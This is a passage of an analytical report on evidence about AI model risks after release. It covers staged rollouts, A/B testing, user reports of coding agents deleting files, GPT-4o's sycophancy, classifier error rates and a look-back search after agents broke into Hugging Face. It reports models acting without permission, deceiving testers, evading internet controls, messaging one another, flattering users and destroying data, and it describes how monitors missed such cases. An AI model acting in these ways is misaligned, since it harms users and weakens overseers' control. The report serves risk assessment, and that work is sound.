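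The full system card appeared on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The preview doesn't seem to have changed the main judgement on cybersecurity. The June announcement had already reported, based on tests with the Chromium and Firefox browsers, that Sol could find bugs but not complete an attack by itself, and the July card reported the same finding.

GPT-6 Astra had a shorter first stage. It went first to a limited set of organisations, and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. In August, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in the model and had paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have such abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment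 test that a model must now pass before even the company's own staff can use it. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI staged the release to let businesses fix weaknesses in their systems. Such a head start can reduce harm even if the developer learns nothing from it.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas (quoted in Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*). The model scored poorly on alignment tests and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t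 Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI saw high levels of deception.

Jain gave only test results as reasons, so there is no public sign that complaints or failure rates from real use decided the matter. Earlier models still influenced the decision indirectly. GPT-6 Astra was the standard of comparison, and one of OpenAI's newer tests came from a real failure in which its agents acted together against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI hasn't said whether this test counted against GPT-6.1.

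A model that scores perfectly on a test built from one incident may still fail in the next. On the day of the GPT-6.1 decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it described as real. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem may not fix the cause, so developers need evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere.

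OpenAI planned to keep building on the same base model, and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention known obstacles when it described its work. GPT-6.1 Astra was held to the standard of GPT-6 Astra, but its replacement did not improve on GPT-6 Astra in every respect.

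### Comparison tests on a share of users

Once a model is widely available, a company can test changes on some of its users. In an A/B test, it gives the new version to a random group and compares them with people who keep the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between large groups is probably due to the change. Random selection also solves the problem of hand-picked partners, but companies mostly use A/B tests to measure whether people like a version and keep coming back.

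Retention is also much easier to measure than rare harm. If 30% of users return the next day, the company needs about 33,000 users in each group to detect a rise to 31%, using the usual settings (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change). To detect a rise in some failure from 10 to 15 per 100,000 sessions, it needs about 780,000 sessions in each group. If it counts only complaints, and users report 5% of failures, it needs about 16 million sessions in each group.

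Larger test groups don't help when users like the harmful behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, although it had looked good in A/B tests. User ratings also leave out people harmed by users, such as someone whose photograph a user turns into a deepfake. A company can partly address this by grading the conversations in both groups for harm, much as OpenAI did when it checked the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol for bad responses about self-harm. The comparison then depends on how good the graders are, and someone has to choose the harms to look for.

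### The argument over learning by release

Defenders of learning by release say that no laboratory can imitate millions of users, and that frequent small steps are safer than holding a model back and then releasing a much more powerful one. Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos Preview gives the second argument some support, since the company relied less on its experience with older models after a large jump in ability. Delay also has drawbacks. OpenAI objected to making government-controlled access permanent because such control keeps useful tools from ordinary users and people who defend computer systems.

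Critics reply that early users differ from later ones. A company can start with trusted partners, who are likely to cause little harm, and then add a random sample of ordinary users, who are more representative, but it can't get both advantages from one small group. Even a random sample only shows what attackers do before they have learned what works.

Slow harms are harder to detect, because a two-week preview can't show whether people become dependent on a chatbot over a year. The company can keep following the first users after it widens access, as drug regulators do after approval, but by then most of the comparison group may have switched to the new model. The company could ask some volunteers to keep the old version for a year, but some of them would probably try a competitor's new model, which would make the comparison less reliable.

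Competition gives developers a reason to cut stages short. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, and thinks trailing companies have even stronger incentives to release despite safety concerns. In August, when OpenAI paused some work on its models and Anthropic did not, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the two might end up on different release timelines. OpenAI's stages have become shorter. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted about two weeks and the GPT-6 Astra preview only days. GPT-6.2 reached the paid ChatGPT plans, the coding tool Codex and outside developers on the same day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Competition may not be the cause, since the GPT-5.6 preview was partly the government's idea and OpenAI had used GPT-6.2 internally before release.

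The GPT-6.1 decision shows that a company will sometimes accept the commercial cost. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that governments should have the power to make such decisions. Barez also wants independent oversight. An outside rule would apply to every company, so none would lose customers to less cautious rivals by following it. The rule could also require developers to publish their stopping rules in advance, so outsiders could see whether a stage had really been a test.

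These remedies work differently for models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first such model since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports. People can keep copies, train away the refusals and run the model where the developer can't see how it is used. The developer therefore can't withdraw the model, and it loses most of the records it would use to decide whether to.

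Supporters of open weights reply that publication lets many more researchers look for faults, and that no single company can then take the model away from people who depend on it. Before publishing the weights, developers can also offer the model only through their own servers, or retrain it to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this retraining for biology and cybersecurity before it published its open model in August 2025. Such retraining helps developers estimate the worst that others could do with the methods known at the time, but people can still apply better methods to the same weights years later.

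## Reports from users in the first days and weeks

Once a model is publicly available, people use it in ways that nobody tried during a preview, and some of them post about what went wrong. Most of these posts describe a single case. A well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and may reveal how it happened, but it can't show how often the failure happens. It also doesn't prove that the model was the cause, since the user or other software could have done the same damage.

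A user's report of lost files may not show what caused the loss. In July 2026, an investor wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost everything on his Mac. On 4 August, a Windows user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also lost a home directory (the folder that holds a person's own files). *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) traces the second loss to an unusual error. The user had asked the agent to look through records of earlier sessions. The agent wrote a command that put a record file's name where a program's name should go, so the shell, the program that runs typed commands, tried to run the file's text. The file began with OpenAI's instructions to the model, which included an example of a command it must never use. That command erases the home directory, and the shell ran it. A filter that looks for dangerous delete commands would not have helped, because the agent's command only named a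 record file.

### How to check a report

Six checks cover most of what can go wrong between a real event and a post about it.

1. Get the session log, since a screenshot leaves out too much. The log should show the user's instructions, every command, and the times. On 22 September, a Mac's Documents folder emptied on the day its owner first installed Codex. According to a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, the log contained no command that deleted the folder, and the Mac's Trash had changed five seconds before the first session began. If the post is accurate, the model probably didn't delete the files, although the app may have. Logs can be incomplete, however. Vaughan also describes a user who lost 417 session transcripts while Codex was running, with no error in any log.

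2. Find out the exact version of the model and the software around it. After the August update to ChatGPT, "GPT-5.6 Sol" still meant the July version in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, as OpenAI explains. Dates alone can expose a mistake. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, blames Sol for a deletion in April, about two months before any customer could use it.

3. Establish what the agent had permission to do. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which stops it from changing files outside the project folder. In full-access mode it has no sandbox and doesn't ask for approval, and OpenAI marks this setting "not recommended" in its documentation.

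4. Try to reproduce the failure on a disposable machine with the same version, settings and instructions. A success proves that the failure is possible. A few clean runs prove little about a rare failure, so it is better to recreate the suspected trigger than to run ordinary tasks and wait.

5. Count independent cases by tracing articles and posts back to the people who had the problem. Much of the coverage of Sol's deletions in July went back to the same two or three developers.

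6. Look for earlier warnings in the system card, the bug tracker and complaints about older models. In the same forum thread, a user reports that Codex deleted almost everything on a drive, about 700 GB, while running GPT-5.4. Such deletions therefore didn't begin with Sol, and a new report of one is better evidence about frequency or severity than about whether the failure exists.

Few reports pass every check. Someone who loses a whole disk may lose the log with it, and a company may refuse to share a log that contains its code. The investigator then has to record which checks the report passed and limit the conclusion to what those checks support.

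### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

OpenAI foresaw this problem because Sol had taken seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI replayed its staff's coding work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* estimates the highest rate on the system card's chart, for getting around restrictions, at about 0.25%, or 1 in 400 tasks. Destructive actions were much rarer, at 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5, according to Vaughan.

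OpenAI called the absolute rates low. Mowshowitz disagreed before the general release, arguing that 1 in 400 was not that low and that the true rate could be higher because users sometimes don't discover what happened. OpenAI advised people to supervise the agent during long tasks. He replied that users increasingly don't, and that the whole idea of the agent is that they don't have to. Mowshowitz notes that Micah Carroll of OpenAI also found the result concerning.

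A separate test measured whether the models could finish a task without overwriting someone else's changes to the files. Sol was slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at avoiding this, but matched it on a combined score that also required finishing the task. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautious instructions to prevent such damage. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid the damage without those instructions, partly so it could work more independently.

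The general release came on 9 July, together with ChatGPT Work, which Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes as rolling out first to the Mac and Windows apps for all tiers of users. Within a week, three developers had reported serious losses, which Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, compares:

| Developer | Reported loss | Evidence or explanation given |
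|---|---|---|
| Matt Shumer | Almost all the files on his Mac | A screenshot of a forced delete command; he had turned on full access |
| Bruno Lemos | A live production database | A screenshot in which the model wrote that it had run "destructive integration tests" by mistake |
| Joey Kudish | Files in his home directory, which he restored from backups | The model finished his task, began an unrequested clean-up, and gave a helper agent a wrong or incomplete path |

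On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He confirmed that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, most commonly in full-access mode with no sandbox and no automatic review of risky actions. The usual error involved $HOME, a variable that stores the location of the user's home directory. The model tried to point $HOME at a temporary folder, but then deleted the real home directory. This can happen if $HOME still has its original value when the clean-up command runs.

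This explanation fits Shumer's case and perhaps Kudish's, but a mistake with $HOME wouldn't explain why tests cleared Lemos's database. OpenAI confirmed the kind of failure and one common mechanism, but not every detail of the three accounts. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wrote that such incidents happen "extremely rarely", but the statement didn't include the number of deletions or sessions.

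Full access clearly mattered. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that Lemos had it on too. But a count of such cases is weak evidence unless we know how common the setting is. With five victims who all had full access on, the chance of this happening by coincidence would be about 0.2% if 30% of all sessions used the setting, but 59% if 90% did. The mechanism is more convincing, because the default sandbox would have blocked a command to delete the home directory.

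OpenAI began fixing the problem the same day. A new version of Codex recognised more forms of forced deletion, and the company promised new instructions for the model and clearer guidance towards safer settings. By 20 August, Codex also checked the target of every deletion before carrying it out, and OpenAI had removed one way users could turn on full access by accident, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI trained the models further against destructive behaviour and told Codex not to reuse variables such as $HOME. OpenAI had dropped its extra cautious instructions before release and added this specific one afterwards. Neither article compares deletion rates before and after the fixes, so it is hard to know how well they worked.

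The reports gave little reason to change the estimate of how often Sol does something destructive. At the estimated rate of 0.019%, a million coding tasks would produce about 190 destructive actions, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that coding agents have millions of users. A handful of complaints is consistent with that rate, but also with much higher or lower ones. OpenAI had also warned that rates from its own staff don't directly measure the risk to customers.

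The other parts of the estimate changed more. The system card's example of a destructive action was the possible loss of unsaved work on a virtual machine. Users reported losing a live database and nearly everything on a computer, which is a good reason to raise the severity estimate. Their reports also showed that some people run the agent with its main safeguards off and no recent backup. The investigation found a specific mistake that OpenAI could fix and that no one could have identified from a rate of 0.019%.

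### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users of GPT-4o found a fault that none of OpenAI's release tests measured. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to the model, which was then the default in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. When one person wrote that they had stopped taking their medication to pursue a spiritual journey, the model answered that it was proud of them, according to Ynetnews' *'We messed up': OpenAI panics over GPT-4o’s overly obedient behavior*. Another user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley towards three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and the model praised the choice. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

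In an account published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users. In a second, on 2 May, it explained why its release process had missed the problem. Offline tests, which are run without real users, had generally looked good, including those of behaviour. Users in the A/B test had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they hadn't named sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time.

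OpenAI therefore had to choose between good A/B test results and a vague sense of unease. It went with the results, and later called this the wrong decision. The results were less independent than they looked, because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test in effect measured whether users liked the model. OpenAI thought the new signal had also weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

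The testers' unease deserved some weight even though nobody could quantify it. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and expert testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 31%. That might not justify cancelling a release, but it easily justifies a few more days of testing to find out what is bothering them.

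OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B test results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, run a trial phase with volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. The trial phase may be the weakest of these measures, since volunteers can enjoy flattery as much as other users do.

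Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into them. These conversations took place about a month before the April update, so the update can't have caused them, and withdrawing it couldn't be expected to solve the whole problem. Assessing the mental-health cases that followed required more than comparing two versions of the model.

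### The claim that GPT-4 had collapsed

Some alarming reports turn out to be less serious when someone checks them. In the first half of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

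Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would therefore get a perfect score and one that always answered "not prime" would get zero, even if neither could tell the difference. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version usually called them prime. The June version usually answered "not prime" whether or not the number was prime, so most of the apparent collapse was a change in the model's default answer.

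Chen and colleagues later revised their paper to include equal numbers of primes and non-primes. On this revised test, the score fell from 84% to 51%, which they attributed partly to the June version less often following instructions to reason step by step. The decline was real but far smaller than the one that had made headlines. Their programming test had a similar weakness. The share of answers that ran as code without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. This was a nuisance for anyone whose software used the answers automatically, but it was not evidence that the model had become worse at programming.

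The users who complained may well have noticed a real change in GPT-4's behavior, but it was a mistake to treat that change as a loss of ability. Anyone who lowered their estimate of the model's dangerous abilities based on the first figures would have made the assessment less accurate.

### Who reports, and which reports spread

Users report a failure publicly only if they notice it, connect it to the model, and are willing to post about it. A missing home directory is obvious, but one user in the OpenAI forum thread lost only a small folder outside the project, which many people would never have noticed. A commenter on Slashdot doubted that the deletions could be extremely rare, since most victims wouldn't post about them and some had signed confidentiality agreements with their employers. This is a good reason not to use the number of posts to estimate how often deletions happen, but they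 could still be rare.

Embarrassment can also discourage users from reporting problems. Other commenters called Shumer and Lemos morons who deserved their losses, so anyone who had chosen the same settings and read those comments had a reason to keep quiet. The bias is worse with sycophancy, because users who recognised the flattery could laugh at it and post examples, while those most affected by it might have given the answer a thumbs-up.

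Which reports get attention also depends on how well known the user is. Shumer later said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had contacted him and offered to help, which few users can expect. This doesn't make Shumer's report less accurate, but the best-known cases over-represent well-connected victims as well as severe failures.

Dramatic stories can also be told with more certainty as they spread. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an automatically written entry in its incident monitor, states as fact that entire databases were deleted and that the incidents affected users globally. Ticong had written more cautiously on 15 July, describing separate incidents with no single confirmed flaw. In the forum thread, one frightened user believed that the problem had spread from a computer to a phone and to colleagues' devices. An ordinary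 syncing service can copy deletions between devices, so someone would need to check a log before concluding that the agent reached the other machines.

Viral cases are a particularly poor way to compare models. Lemos wrote that nothing like this had happened to him with any other model. Yet in *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026), a developer blames Claude Fable for wiping his machine in August and says Codex helped him recover the files. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how Anthropic's Claude Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, which the owner recovered only because Apple's cloud service still had copies. Docker has a commercial interest in such stories because it sells software for isolating programs, but the details can still be right. None of these cases shows which model deletes files more often, because that requires knowing the number of sessions and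 the permissions for each.

### The mistake of dismissing anecdotes

Some people respond to these problems by ignoring individual reports. In AkitaOnRails' *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026), a developer describes running coding agents for five months with every permission check off and never losing a file. The developer therefore first suspects that people who lost files wrote bad prompts.

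The developer's five months without a destructive action are weaker evidence than they seem. If the developer ran 20 tasks a day, the total would be about 3,000. At Sol's rate of 0.019%, there would be a 57% chance of seeing no destructive actions in that many tasks. Sol had also been generally available for only two days when the article appeared, so almost all of the developer's experience must have come from other models. At GPT-5.5's rate of 0.003%, the chance of seeing no destructive actions would be about 91%. The developer's experience and Shumer's are both what one would expect if the system card was right.

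Bad prompts probably explain some losses, but a risk assessment has to include any prompt that many people would write, because such prompts are part of normal use. One person in the forum thread had asked Codex, with full access, to clean up "junk" without defining it, and accepted that the wording could have caused the deletion. The assessment also has to include settings that many people would choose. Another user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* lost about 240 GB after turning on full access, and explained that in the sandbox the agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. If a safeguard gets in the way of ordinary work, some users will switch it off, and the developer should lower its estimate of how much harm the safeguard prevents.

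## What developers find in their own records

Developers usually keep records of conversations and agent sessions, so they can look for failures without waiting for someone to post about them. They can count failures that no user noticed, measure total use, and search earlier months when a new problem comes to light. These records are the best evidence of how often a model misbehaves, but a count of failures includes only those that the developer's software or staff recognised in the records they searched.

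### Counting a rare behaviour

The developer usually draws a random sample of conversations and uses a classifier, a program that is often another language model, to label whether each one contains a given kind of misbehaviour. People then check some of the labels. OpenAI automatically labelled the replayed conversations in its GPT-5.6 card, and warned that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

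Developers also run classifiers while a model is working. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's own training and tests. Detectors that need little computing inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. The layers are necessary because a single classifier produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare.

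Suppose the company with the coding agent runs a classifier on a million sessions, and in 200 of them the agent tried to delete the wrong files. The classifier flags 90% of those 200 sessions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempt | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless session | 9,998 | 989,802 | 999,800 |
| Total | 10,178 | 989,822 | 1,000,000 |

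Only 1.8% of the flagged sessions contain a real attempt. A company that reported the share of sessions flagged as its failure rate would overstate the problem by a factor of about 51. Even if the classifier flagged only 0.1% of harmless sessions, 85% of its flags would be false, because there are 5,000 harmless sessions for every one that contains a real attempt.

In principle, the company can correct for these errors with a standard formula:

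true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Here the formula gives the correct rate, (1.0178% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.02%. But it works for rare behaviours only if the company knows the false-positive rate almost exactly. If the real rate is 0.98% and the company believes it is 1%, the formula gives a negative number of failures. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, the company would have to run the classifier on nearly four million sessions it already knew were harmless.

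It is better to have people check the flagged sessions. If staff read a random 1,000 of the 10,178 flagged sessions and confirm 18 attempts, the company can estimate that the full flagged set contains about 183 attempts, with a 95% interval from 109 to 290. When staff read 50,000 sessions chosen at random from all sessions, flagged or not, they found only 10 attempts. So the classifier is useful even though nearly all its flags are wrong, because attempts are much more common among the sessions it flags.

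The attempts that the classifier missed are harder to count. If staff read 10,000 of the unflagged sessions, they will probably find none of the 20 missed attempts. By the rule of three, finding none would mean there could be almost 300. The company can also test the classifier on attempts it already knows about, such as those from complaints. But users complain about failures that are easy to see, and a classifier may catch those more often than the rest.

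### From mental-health cases to a weekly estimate

In 2025, news reports and lawsuits described people who became delusional or suicidal during long conversations with ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide that April, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases were good evidence that conversations with ChatGPT could go badly wrong, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many similar conversations there were.

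On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates from its own traffic. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
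| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, and that small differences in method could change the numbers a lot. For example, if a typical user sent 50 messages a week and a hypothetical classifier wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, it would wrongly flag about 0.05% of users every week, which is most of the 0.07% in the first row. Judging that figure requires knowing the error rate per user, which can be much higher than the error rate per message.

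The estimates also count people in distress whether or not ChatGPT made them worse. About 5% of American adults say they have seriously thought about suicide in the past year, so many of the 1.2 million would have been in danger anyway. How often the model responds badly to these people is more useful for a risk assessment. OpenAI estimated that its latest update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the earlier GPT-5. These judgements are uncertain, because the clinicians who graded responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

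Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, objected in the *New York Times* that the company had published the prevalence figures without comparing them with earlier months. The objection is strong because a single week's figure can't show whether the problem was growing or whether the sycophantic GPT-4o had made it worse, and OpenAI had the older conversations it would need to find out. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for all chatbots relies on the October figures, so any error in them carries over.

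The estimates led OpenAI to add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. Its newer forecast of 0.02% for GPT-5.6 Sol counts bad replies rather than people in distress, so it doesn't show whether more or fewer users are in crisis than in 2025.

### Misuse that developers found

Developers have also used their records to correct their expectations about who would misuse a model and how. When OpenAI first let outside developers use GPT-3, in 2020, it prepared mainly for misleading political content, much as it had with GPT-2. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which OpenAI published in 2022, reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.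 OpenAI had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common.

This shows that a release assessment can leave out the most common harms. It doesn't prove that the fear of disinformation was wrong, because spam is repetitive and easy to spot, while a competent propagandist tries to look like an ordinary customer.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. For the cyberattacks, Anthropic tried to judge uplift from the speed, scale and depth of each operation. One group of criminals used a single stolen login token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its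 customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A spy whom Anthropic links to Russia spent several days analysing a stolen drone vision system and recovered details of an unannounced product.

Anthropic concludes that one person can now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an expert judgement, because nobody can observe the same attack without AI. The criminals may have been unusually skilled, and some had run similar thefts before they used AI. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they can't be used to estimate AI's average effect. They are good evidence that AI can greatly increase what a criminal is able to do, but weak evidence of how often it does so.

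An AI developer also sees only part of an attack. One attacker spent about three weeks using an AI account key stolen from a victim, and activity on such an account initially looks like a legitimate customer's. Some of the reported damage is based on the attackers' own claims, including one that they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes.

Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and credits their safeguards. Every cyber case involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The safeguards may well have helped, but Fable 5 was publicly available for less than three of the nine months, so attackers had less time to misuse it. Anthropic thinks that AI's help across a whole operation currently matters more than its ability to find new software flaws, which gets more public attention. If so, a company that mainly assesses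 its newest model's most advanced abilities may overlook much of the harm that people already do with its older models.

### The Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's search

A look-back search is a search of stored records for earlier cases of a newly discovered problem. In the summer of 2026, one search found break-ins that a developer had missed for months.

In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the first results of that search, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller chronology of the OpenAI case.

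| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | A Claude model breaks into a real system during a test, and nobody notices |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, but its leaders don't learn of the messages |
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face's systems |
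| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its search and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has found three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
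| August | Anthropic discovers that its search left out some records, which contain the January incident |

In its first search, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which spanned six runs. The earliest was from April, and all three happened in a contractor's test environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained on 2 September that Anthropic had not explained which models and dates the search covered, or whether it could now rule out other incidents.

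While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, the January break-in, in a set of tests with internet access that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched.

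The first search failed because it left out the relevant records, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped. The wider search is more reassuring, particularly since it found all four known incidents again. But Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search, so the search may be worse at finding a kind of break-in nobody has seen.

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they thought the targets were part of a simulation. Later it reran parts of the most serious session, in which Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually continued anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence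 in whatever way let it carry on, and says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the model's account. Anthropic also learned from the incidents that faults it already knew about could have more severe consequences than it had thought.

### Claims that a company would have noticed

Risk assessments often rely on the argument that if a model had been doing something dangerous, the company would have noticed. The disclosures are a rare chance to check that argument. Anthropic had noticed none of the four incidents before it went looking, and neither had the two affected organisations it could reach in July. If Anthropic had had a 50% chance of noticing each incident, the chance of missing all four would have been only about 6%. That calculation assumes the incidents were independent, which isn't entirely true because all four involved the same contractor.

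A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when the developer was more likely to notice a problem. A company that starts at a 10% probability that a dangerous behaviour exists, and then sees no sign of it, should lower that probability to about 0.6% if it had a 95% chance of noticing the behaviour, but only to about 9% if it had a 10% chance.

In July, OpenAI's main monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. METR had been reassured that OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol, but that reassurance now seems valid only for the activity OpenAI was monitoring. Anthropic's records already contained the January break-in when it argued in April that dangerous goals in its earlier models would probably have shown up during heavy use. The break-in doesn't refute that argument, because Anthropic found no sign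 that any of these models had goals beyond the assigned task, but it shows that a serious incident could go unnoticed in those records for months.

Both companies have since tested whether their newer monitors would have caught the incidents. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it had improved that system using what it learned from the incident, which makes the result less impressive. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that everything was simulated, and more monitors of that kind would have made the same mistake.

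People can also see a warning without acting on it. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs about seven weeks before the July alert, and OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it passed warnings on. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-level alert is false. A company that claims it would have noticed a danger should therefore be able to say which activity it monitors, how often the monitors catch known cases, and who must act on an alert.

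### OpenAI's cyber rating after the incident

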